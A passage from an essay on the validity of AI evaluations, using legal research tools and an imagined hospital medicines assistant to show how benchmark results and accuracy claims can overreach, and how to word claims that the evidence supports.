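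*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) suggests how large such a gap can be. The experiment used CaseHOLD, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage from an American court opinion and picks which of five summaries describes what a cited case decided. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right one 88.2% of the time, close to Reynolds's invented 90%. Demir then added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the right summary with one from another case. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong summary 37.8% of the time, and the other five text-writing models did so more often, up to 86%. These were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings. Stronger ones may do better, but the standard score would not show whether they do, because the standard questions always include the right answer.

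### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, made a similar leap when they marketed their first AI tools. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database for relevant documents and give them to a language model to write the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies inferred from how they had built the tools that the answers would be reliable, and they published no evidence that this followed.

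In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not choose them according to the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source did not support. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, missed the point of the question or gave no citations.

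| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April | 65% | 18% | Over 17% |
| Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI | 22 March to 22 April | About 20% | 62% | Over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (also Thomson Reuters) | 23 to 27 May | 42% | 25% | About 33% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so the search helped. But a sound database could not guarantee a correct answer. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and linked to a court decision. The citation was free of hallucination only in the sense that the case existed, because the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that decision.

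Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including 22 that rested on a false premise, to find out whether the companies had solved the problem. The audit is convincing for that purpose, but its percentages are not error rates for ordinary legal work.

The Magesh study is weaker evidence about missing cases. Reynolds treats its incomplete answers as instances of the omissions in his memo example, but this seems wrong. A lawyer can see at once that a tool has refused to answer or cited nothing, but nothing in an answer shows that a case is missing. Magesh and colleagues also counted partial answers as correct if what they contained was right, so an answer that left out an important case could have been counted as correct.

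The products have changed since the April tests. LexisNexis later released a second generation of its tool, which Magesh and colleagues did not test. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal technology site, notes that the audit also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, from January 2025, and the August 2025 release of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. It adds that both companies disputed the findings and that Thomson Reuters reported a lower rate in its internal tests.

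*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested later tools from both companies that compare the laws of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI, through Protégé, got 64%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key, and checking the citations it gave could not reveal the missing provisions.

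The task differed from the one in 2024, so the scores do not show whether the products have improved. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. When Afane and colleagues corrected it for STARA, a research tool some of them had helped build, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools.

Even results for a single product may not together support a broad claim if the test conditions change. On 24 of the questions, Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers when Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

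Court records show that errors have continued with later tools, but not how often they occur. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerned a brief that a lawyer's office prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the brief cited genuine authorities but attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for something it did not support.

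### Studies that meet but leave something out

A combined prediction can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose several systems write memos for the same requests, and a benchmark score predicts how often their drafts contain a defect. Lawyers then review those same drafts and catch 90% of the defects. To predict the quality of the final memos from the benchmark score, one needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

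Here B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft and Z is the state of the memo after review. The sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. The benchmark study gives P(D | B), the chance of a defective draft from a system with a given score. The review study gives only P(Z | D), which is an average over all the systems. The formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review in drafts from systems with that score.

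The average is a safe substitute if

Z ⊥ B | D

This means once we know the state of the draft, the benchmark score gives no further information about what review will achieve. The condition fails if better systems make errors that are harder to see. Reynolds calls the result a transmission failure.

He gives no figures for the two kinds of system, so these are hypothetical. Suppose a weaker and a stronger system each write 1,000 drafts, and each defective draft has either an invented citation or a missing case, but not both. Reviewers catch every invented citation but only half of the missing cases.

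| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented citation | 290 | 30 |
| Drafts with a missing case | 10 | 70 |
| Defects caught in review | 295 | 65 |
| Defects left in the final memos | 5 | 35 |
| Defects predicted from the average catch rate | 30 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 defects, or 90%. After review, the stronger system's drafts still contain seven times as many defects as the weaker system's. Applying the 90% average to both systems would give a third as many. The stronger system does write better drafts, as the benchmark found, and the review study's average is correct, but a firm that relied on the two results together would buy the wrong system.

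In this example, the firm could repair the prediction by counting the two kinds of defect separately. Reynolds considers the objection that this makes the example a case of spurious adjacency after all, since "defect" was too vague a description of the outcome. He accepts that a finer description would expose the mismatch, but somebody first has to know that missing cases are harder to spot, and comparing the two studies' descriptions would not reveal that.

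The hospital would run the same risk if it kept assuming after an update that staff catch four out of five of the assistant's wrong answers. If the new version makes fewer but more plausible mistakes, staff may catch a smaller share of them.

Results that share a weakness also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. On one of Demir's altered questions, all six text-writing models chose the same wrong summary, so a lawyer who asked all six would have received the same wrong answer each time.

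### A law firm tests its own requests

Reynolds uses an imaginary study to show what better evidence would look like. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The maker of the underlying model reports a high score on a legal benchmark, but the benchmark supplies the relevant texts with its questions.

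The firm wants to use the product for two kinds of request: whether a court would enforce a termination clause in an employment contract, and how much notice an employer owes a dismissed worker, known as reasonable notice. The firm takes 200 requests of each kind from its later closed files, which it had not used to set up the product, with at most one per client file. Two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request before the product writes anything.

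The product then drafts two memos per request, one under normal conditions and one after the testers add similar-looking but irrelevant cases to its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions, and scorers who do not know which version they are reading check each memo before and after review. A memo is defective if a citation cannot be traced to a source, if a cited passage does not support the statement it is cited for, or if a listed authority is missing.

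The firm sets its rule in advance and will tolerate defects in up to 3% of final memos. A use is supported if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. A use is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or if even one such citation remains. Any other result leaves the use unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on final defect rate | Citations leading nowhere | Verdict |
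|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The supported result and the unresolved one differ by a single memo. Two defects in 200 is a rate of 1%, but a true rate slightly above 3% could still produce so few by chance. Eight more memos without a defect would have brought the upper bound on the true rate below 3%. However, a firm that keeps adding memos until it gets the verdict it wants is no longer following the rule it set in advance.

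Samples of 200 are also small for this rule. A workflow with a true defect rate of 1%, a third of what the firm tolerates, would produce at most one defect in 200 memos only about 40% of the time. A product that is good enough will therefore often get the verdict "unresolved", which the firm should not read as a failure.

Pooling the two kinds of request would have hidden how much more review helped with termination memos than with notice memos. Under normal conditions, review cut defective termination memos from 38 to 1, but defective notice memos only from 52 to 18. The combined reduction is 79%. Applied to each kind separately, that average would predict 8 defective termination memos and 11 defective notice memos, when the actual numbers were 1 and 18. The pooled result would also have failed the firm's rule, so the firm would have rejected a use that the evidence supports.

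The supported verdict applies only to termination-clause requests, with this version of the product and this review procedure. It does not cover memos that nobody reviews, another office, or a later version of the model or database.

It also does not confirm that the model's benchmark score was a good guide. The firm tested only one product, so the score was the same for all 400 requests and could not explain why only some memos failed. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several products on the same requests and see whether the higher-scoring ones wrote better drafts. For this decision, the local study replaces the benchmark. The firm could have reached the same verdicts without the benchmark, although it might still use benchmark scores to choose which products to test. In the same way, a sample of real questions from the hospital's wards would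 replace the pharmacists' 97%, whether or not the two figures agreed.

All the results in this example are invented, so they show how to reason from such a study, not how any actual product performs. The study would also be expensive, with 800 drafts to score before and after review. Reynolds accepts that a firm could begin with a smaller check of old files and a period in which the product runs alongside normal work without affecting it, but that would justify only a narrower use.

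### What an average leaves out

A report can also omit information that the next study needs. Suppose the maker updates the medicines assistant, the pharmacists rerun their 300 questions, and 291 pass again. If the reports give only the totals, readers can't tell whether the same nine questions failed both times or whether those nine now pass and nine that used to pass now fail.

Reynolds separates these cases with two measures. If δᵢ is the change in the score on question i and N is the number of questions, the net change and the instability are

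L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ

INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|

L is zero both when no question's result changes and when nine new passes offset nine new failures. INS counts changes in either direction, so it is zero in the first case and 18/300, or 0.06, in the second. If all nine new failures concern doses for children, the children's ward has good reason to stop using the assistant, but its staff could not learn this from a report that gave only the total.

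This kind of cancelling does happen. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the typical net change in the score was less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. The comparisons shared questions and related models, so they are not independent.

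INS misses errors that stay the same, as does a replay in which pharmacists read only the changed answers. If the assistant recommends the same nine overdoses before and after the update, both L and INS are zero.

An overall score also depends on the mix of questions in the test. In the audit by Magesh and colleagues, accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise and lower on the kinds closest to lawyers' real work. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also notes that hallucinations can vary substantially with the type of legal question. A firm that sees only the overall score cannot reweight it to match its own mix of requests.

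Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the result for every question, along with its type and the settings used. If the questions are confidential, developers could show them to an outside auditor instead of the public. A reader who looks for the worst results can still overestimate the decline, because the tenth of questions that deteriorated most in one noisy run will have done so partly by bad luck. Reynolds's remedy is to use half of the runs to pick out those questions and the other half to measure how much worse they became.

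### Whether this adds anything to Kane

Kane's account of validity already requires people to state and support their inferences, including the assumption that two studies fit together, so Reynolds may seem to have only renamed that assumption.

Reynolds concedes that Kane's theory has no gap, but questions Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. The remark applies only if the links form a chain, and with AI they often don't, because different organisations made them for different purposes. In Reynolds's example, the weaker of the two legal results was 90%, yet a fifth of the memos were defective, so judging by the weakest link would overestimate their quality.

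This reply is fair, but it makes the contribution practical, since someone who applied Kane's method thoroughly would find the same gaps. Reynolds's checklist makes them harder to overlook, and much of it is clerical work, such as comparing the dates and versions in two reports. The checklist won't reveal that reviewers miss one kind of error more than another, and people can fill in every field and still rely on a poor answer key. Reynolds has not tested whether evaluators who use it make better decisions, and he suggests comparing them with evaluators who don't.

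## How to state the claim a test supports

The hospital can use Reynolds's checklist to find where two results don't connect, but somebody still has to write the memo telling the wards about the assistant. Most nurses will never see the test. If they read only "97% accurate" in the memo, they can't tell that pharmacists wrote the questions, that the AI grader was lenient or that the test took place in one week in October.

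*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) traces exaggerated claims about AI to evaluators who do not state clearly what they are testing before they start. It finds this fault in both automated benchmarks and red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Evaluators who write their definitions afterwards can easily fit them to the results. For example, if the pharmacists decide only after marking whether a missing warning counts as an error, they can choose the rule that gives the better score.

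### Writing the claim

The pharmacists should write down the system, the cases, the conditions and the scoring rule before the test, and add the rest once they have the answers.

1. Name the system as tested, including the model version, the tools and the standing instructions. If the maker won't disclose the version, say that it is unknown.
2. Describe the cases and how somebody chose them. "300 questions our pharmacists wrote" is better than "300 clinical questions", because it tells the reader that no nurse asked them.
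3. Give the conditions that could have changed the result, such as web search and the number of attempts per question.
4. State the scoring rule and who applied it.
5. Report the result as a count, with a margin of error for any claim about further questions. If accuracy differs between types of question, give each type separately.
6. Give the date.
7. List what nobody tested. The full list has no end, so include what readers are most likely to assume was part of the test.
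8. Name the changes that would require a new test.

For the medicines assistant, the result might read as follows.

> In the first week of October 2026, the assistant correctly answered 285 of 300 questions that our pharmacists had written about medicines we stock. It got 237 of 240 routine questions right and 48 of 60 complex ones. We tested the version installed at the time (the maker does not publish version numbers), with web search on and default settings, and asked each question once. Pharmacists marked every answer by hand against a key they had rechecked. If these questions are typical of others our pharmacists would write, we expect the assistant to answer 92% to 97% of such questions correctly. We have not tested questions as ward staff type them, questions about herbal supplements, or what happens to patients when staff act on the answers. We will test again if the maker changes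 the model or the search, before a new ward starts using the assistant, and in any case by April 2027.

The fixed date at the end is a precaution in case the maker changes something without telling the hospital.

### Separating what happened from what follows

Most of that paragraph reports what the pharmacists did and saw. The sentence with the 92% to 97% range extends the result from these 300 questions to others like them. It begins with "if" so that anyone who copies the sentence into another document copies the assumption along with the number.

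Other people in the hospital will want to infer more than the test alone supports. Each further inference needs its own assumption, and it helps to write down in advance what evidence would count against that assumption.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It would get 92% to 97% of similar questions right | The questions behave like independent random draws from those the pharmacists might have written | Several failures trace back to one web page |
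| It is as accurate now as in October | Neither the assistant nor the pages it reads have changed in a way that matters | A rerun gives many more new failures than new passes |
| It would do as well on the wards | Staff ask the same mix of questions and include the same details | A log shows more complex questions, or many that leave out the patient's weight |
| Staff will catch most of its mistakes | They catch this version's mistakes as often as they caught the last version's | The new mistakes are harder to spot |

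The last row combines a result about the assistant with a result about the staff, so by Reynolds's argument it needs its own evidence. The hospital can use the same verdicts as the imaginary law firm and mark an inference as unresolved.

Even the count of 285 assumes that the rechecked key is right. No wording can remove every assumption, but a reader can see which ones a particular decision depends on. For example, a nurse who asks only routine questions has little reason to worry about the complex ones.

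Claims about rare events need particular care, because a report of zero events sounds stronger than it is. Kaur's "claims ladder" is a table showing how large a test each kind of safety claim requires. Current public benchmarks have at most 2,100 questions. That is enough to support every claim on the ladder if the model causes harm once in 100 attempts, but if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, they support only an upper bound. In Kaur's example the bound is 1 in 174, which by the rule of three would take about 520 answers, all harmless, to justify. Kaur argues that a laboratory in this position should publish the bound instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs. That report would be true, but many readers would probably imagine a rate far below 1 in 174.

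### Three overclaims and their replacements

The hospital's managers might prefer something shorter than the full paragraph. The table sets three tempting phrases beside sentences that the pharmacists' evidence supports.

| Overclaim | Supported sentence | Study needed for stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| "97% accurate in our hospital" | "It correctly answered 285 of 300 questions our pharmacists wrote." | Hand marking of a random sample of real questions from every ward |
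| "Backed by reliable sources" | "The cited page supported 190 of the 200 statements we checked, and 171 of those 190 were true." | A new check against independent evidence, broken down by site and including recent medicines |
| "Safe to use" | "A senior pharmacist judged none of the 300 answers dangerous. We have not studied what happens to patients." | A randomised trial comparing staff with and without the assistant |

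The claim "97% accurate in our hospital" uses the AI grader's figure instead of the pharmacists', and nobody has measured the assistant's accuracy in the hospital. If half of the staff's questions are complex, the hand-marked results suggest about 89%. If pharmacists marked the answers to a random sample of 300 real questions and 279 were right, the hospital could write that the assistant was "about 93% accurate on questions our staff asked in November", with a margin of error from roughly 90% to 95%. That claim is stronger despite the lower number because it is about answers that staff actually received.

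The test gives much better evidence for "backed" than for "reliable" in the claim "backed by reliable sources", since a tenth of the supported statements were false. If the maker limited the search to the regulator's site, the pharmacists would need a new sample, because the assistant might then rely on less relevant pages or fail to answer some questions.

Probably no study could justify the claim "safe to use", because it doesn't specify which patients, which staff or what the staff would do without the AI. A trial of realistic size could support a claim such as "reduced dose errors from 5% to 4% on our adult wards". A similar claim about serious injuries would require far more doses than one hospital could check, so the hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals' or limit its claim to dose errors.

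The DualChem benchmark shows how easily a description can go further than the data. Scale AI released it in October 2026 as a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark is meant to help measure uplift, the help that a novice gets from a model beyond what they already know. The results in the article are about the models, which answered about half of the questions correctly (about 67% for the best ones) and usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially harmful.

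Those results support the claim that the best models know a good deal of relevant chemistry and seldom refuse to share it, but they do not show how much further a novice would get with their help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes uplift studies as comparing people who use AI with a status quo such as an internet search. The trial of medical advice showed that a model's own score can be a poor predictor of what its users achieve. NIST's draft guidance on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February.

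### Guidance on reporting results

NIST has also drafted guidance on how to word claims. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary guidance covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing an objective to reporting the results.

Practice 3.3 in NIST's draft is to report qualified claims. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute, and should avoid generalising a result beyond its intended scope.

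The researchers from Princeton University who commented on the draft supported this practice but wanted it to be more specific. They would warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability or assuming that a more accurate model is also more reliable. They also want claims to state whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right may be a good aid to someone who reviews its output but inadequate on its own. By that standard, the hospital's paragraph is missing a sentence about whether nurses should confirm a dose before giving it.

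The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) identifies two gaps in the NIST draft. The draft's practice on qualified claims is aimed at technical readers, although insurers already use test results to price liability cover for AI. The draft also gives no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. The Box Commons promotes independent certification of AI agents, so it has an interest in such rules. But both criticisms apply to the hospital, where most readers are not technical and the product may change every few weeks.

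The international network's July 2026 guidance excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out, because a precise definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. But an evaluator could follow its advice on running a test and still write "97% accurate in our hospital".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. The network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity concerns errors inside the test, and external validity concerns whether the result holds outside it. A developer who signs the code therefore can't satisfy it just by adding a caveat that real use may differ. But the chapter is for developers of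 the most powerful models, so the company that sells the hospital its assistant probably wouldn't have to follow it.

STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests when they publish reports on new models, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Much of it would suit any evaluation, though a hospital would have to adapt it.

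All this guidance mainly tells evaluators what to disclose. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further and proposes that regulators require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications.

They list three assumptions for a test of whether an existing model is dangerous: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

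When a test uses one task as a stand-in for a more dangerous one, a model's failure is reassuring only if the dangerous task can't be done without the skill tested. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure, as a stand-in for helping to make a biological weapon. If someone could make the weapon without that skill, such as by paying a company to do the laboratory work, the model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

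Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions needed to predict whether future models will be dangerous. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop. They think many of the assumptions they list can't currently be justified, especially for AI systems acting on their own. When assumptions can't be justified, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests, and regulators should halt development.

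The two parts of this proposal can be adopted separately. Declaring assumptions takes little effort and is useful even for a medicines assistant. Halting development whenever an important assumption lacks support would stop a great deal of work, as Barnett and Thiergart's own assessment implies. Whether halting is justified depends mostly on how likely and how severe the feared catastrophe is, which evaluation methods can't determine.

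*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a more flexible rule, under which the evidence required depends on how severe errors would be, who would suffer them, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. The paper also divides the work between the provider, which supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it is known to fail, and the organisation using the system, which justifies applying that evidence to its own setting. The maker of the medicines assistant might reasonably publish the assistant's accuracy on a standard test, but only the hospital can find out what its nurses ask.

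### How far practice falls short

Few published results include the information this guidance calls for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences by a team of 29 experts. The review found patterns in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in their tasks and in their scoring that undermine the claims researchers base on those benchmarks. This matters most for abstract qualities such as "safety" and "robustness", because two benchmarks can use the same word for different things.

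In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how organisations report scores. They built a tool that combines public records of test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring measure, they checked whether the records included the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

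At least one of those settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. The model's output length limit was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature in 93.9%. For agents, the tool also checks for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no record included either.

Reuel and colleagues also found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results reported by both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. Developers know best how they ran their own tests, so they should find these settings the easiest to report.

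Outsiders seldom check a score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those differences may mean little. But without the settings, a reader can't tell whether two scores differ because of chance, a different prompt or a mistake.

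Reuel and colleagues scored each benchmark on 28 items of documentation, such as its purpose and known limitations, and found a median completeness of 10.7%, which is probably too low. Many of those items come from a separate collection of automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark therefore had no entry, and some of the missing information may be in a paper that the tool generating the descriptions did not process. A similar problem could affect the 96.5%, because some of the results came from leaderboards that may have dropped details from the original reports. Still, a buyer who consults a leaderboard won't see any details it dropped.

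### Regulators and accuracy claims

A few companies have had to defend an accuracy figure to a regulator. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Workado had also told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, and independent testing on general text found it right 53% of the time.

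The settlement, which became final that August, bars Workado from making claims about how effective such products are unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado's advertising omitted which kinds of text its accuracy figure applied to. A 98% score on academic abstracts could badly mislead a teacher checking essays or an editor checking blog posts.

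A case in Texas was closer to the hospital's situation. Pieces Technologies sold an AI product that summarised patients' records for staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

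Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises figures of this kind, it must explain clearly what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or should know of. The definition of an error matters because a company that counts only "severe" errors can report a far lower rate than one that counts every false statement.

By the rule of three, people would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a bound of 1 in 100,000 on their rate by testing alone.

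Neither regulator prescribed a particular test or a minimum score. The FTC required evidence to exist before the claim, and the Texas settlement required the company to explain its numbers. Both cases ended in agreements rather than court rulings, and both came after customers had seen the advertising. A hospital can ask for the same evidence and definitions before it signs a contract, without waiting for a regulator.

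### Whether anyone reads the caveats

Busy people may skip careful wording. The hospital's paragraph is well over a hundred words long, and a manager may remember only that the assistant passed. Corporate Compliance Insights, commenting on a NIST draft about evaluation, warns compliance staff that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. It recommends asking whether the organisation learned from the evaluation what it needed to know about the system in its intended use.

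The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed also said people in their field have little time to piece together technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore has a summary view in plain language. It shows that the way testers prompted the model "is not documented" rather than listing the missing settings. For each benchmark, it describes what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience. Interviewees liked the view, and one called the time saved "huge". But Reuel and colleagues haven't yet tested its usability systematically, so it isn't clear whether people make better decisions with it.

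The hospital can make its caveats harder to lose by putting them in the main part of the sentence. "Correct on 285 of our 300 test questions" is hardly longer than "95% accurate", and anyone who quotes it in full also mentions the test. A footnote about the test would probably be left out the first time someone copied the figure into a slide.

Different readers also need different versions of the claim. The manager deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the whole paragraph, but a nurse with a patient waiting does not need a confidence interval. The nurse's screen could display, "In our test, this assistant got one in five complex questions wrong. If your patient has kidney disease or takes several medicines, phone the pharmacy." The pharmacists could show this to 20 nurses and ask them when they would phone. If half of them misunderstood, the wording would need revision even if it was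 accurate.

### Caveats as an excuse

Vendors might also welcome qualified claims for the wrong reason, which is that the qualifications help them shift blame to users. Many AI products carry a notice saying that the product can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If a patient is harmed, the vendor can point to this notice and blame the nurse who relied on the product's answer.

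A notice like that is true of every AI product, so it gives the nurse no information about this one. A useful caveat would be false of some other product. "We have not tested questions about children" is specific enough that a maker who writes it can't credibly sell the assistant to a children's ward. Prominence also matters, because the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

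Even with specific caveats, a vendor that has tested very little can publish one modest, true sentence and a long list of things it didn't test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* addresses this by giving organisations duties to substantiate the claim, limit reliance on it to what the evidence justifies, and provide a way to challenge and correct it. It adds that a completed documentation checklist does not show that the evidence supports the claim. For the hospital, limiting reliance would mean keeping the assistant off the children's ward until someone has tested it there, and the contract would state who pays for that test.

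### When demanding more evidence leaves none

A stricter standard could also backfire. If every claim required a random sample from every ward and a randomised trial, most hospitals would do no testing and would decide based on a sales presentation. David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI policy, makes a general version of this argument in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. He accepts most criticisms of AI evaluations but considers ignoring evaluations as serious a mistake as trusting them. Policymakers who reject imperfect tests usually decide without any evidence. He adds that the first data point is the most valuable.

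Suppose one pharmacist has under two hours and tests the medicines assistant on 20 complex questions. If it gets six wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Even the low end is probably more than the hospital would accept, so the pharmacist has learned enough to reject the product. If the assistant gets all 20 right, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, so the test can't show that it is good enough.

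The rule is to claim no more than the evidence supports. A test of 20 questions supports a claim about those 20 questions, which takes a few minutes to write and needs no further data. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who are much stricter than Manheim about safety claims, think developers should probably run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

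Manheim goes further and writes that even bad evaluations give some information, especially when recipients understand what was tested. The argument depends largely on that condition. A nurse who used to phone the pharmacy about kidney doses, but stops because she read "97% accurate" in a memo, is worse off than if nobody had tested the assistant. She would have a reason to keep phoning if the memo reported the same result as 48 correct answers to 60 complex questions.

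Manheim also points out that information has no value, in a formal sense, unless it could change what somebody does. This suggests a way to decide how much testing to demand. The hospital could let staff use the assistant now to find the regulator's page on a medicine, since they would read the page themselves and could easily notice if it was the wrong one. It could wait for results on the sample of real questions before letting them rely on the assistant for routine doses. For an injection of concentrated potassium, where nobody could reverse a mistake in time and staff can usually phone a pharmacist, it might decide that no test it could practically run would be enough.
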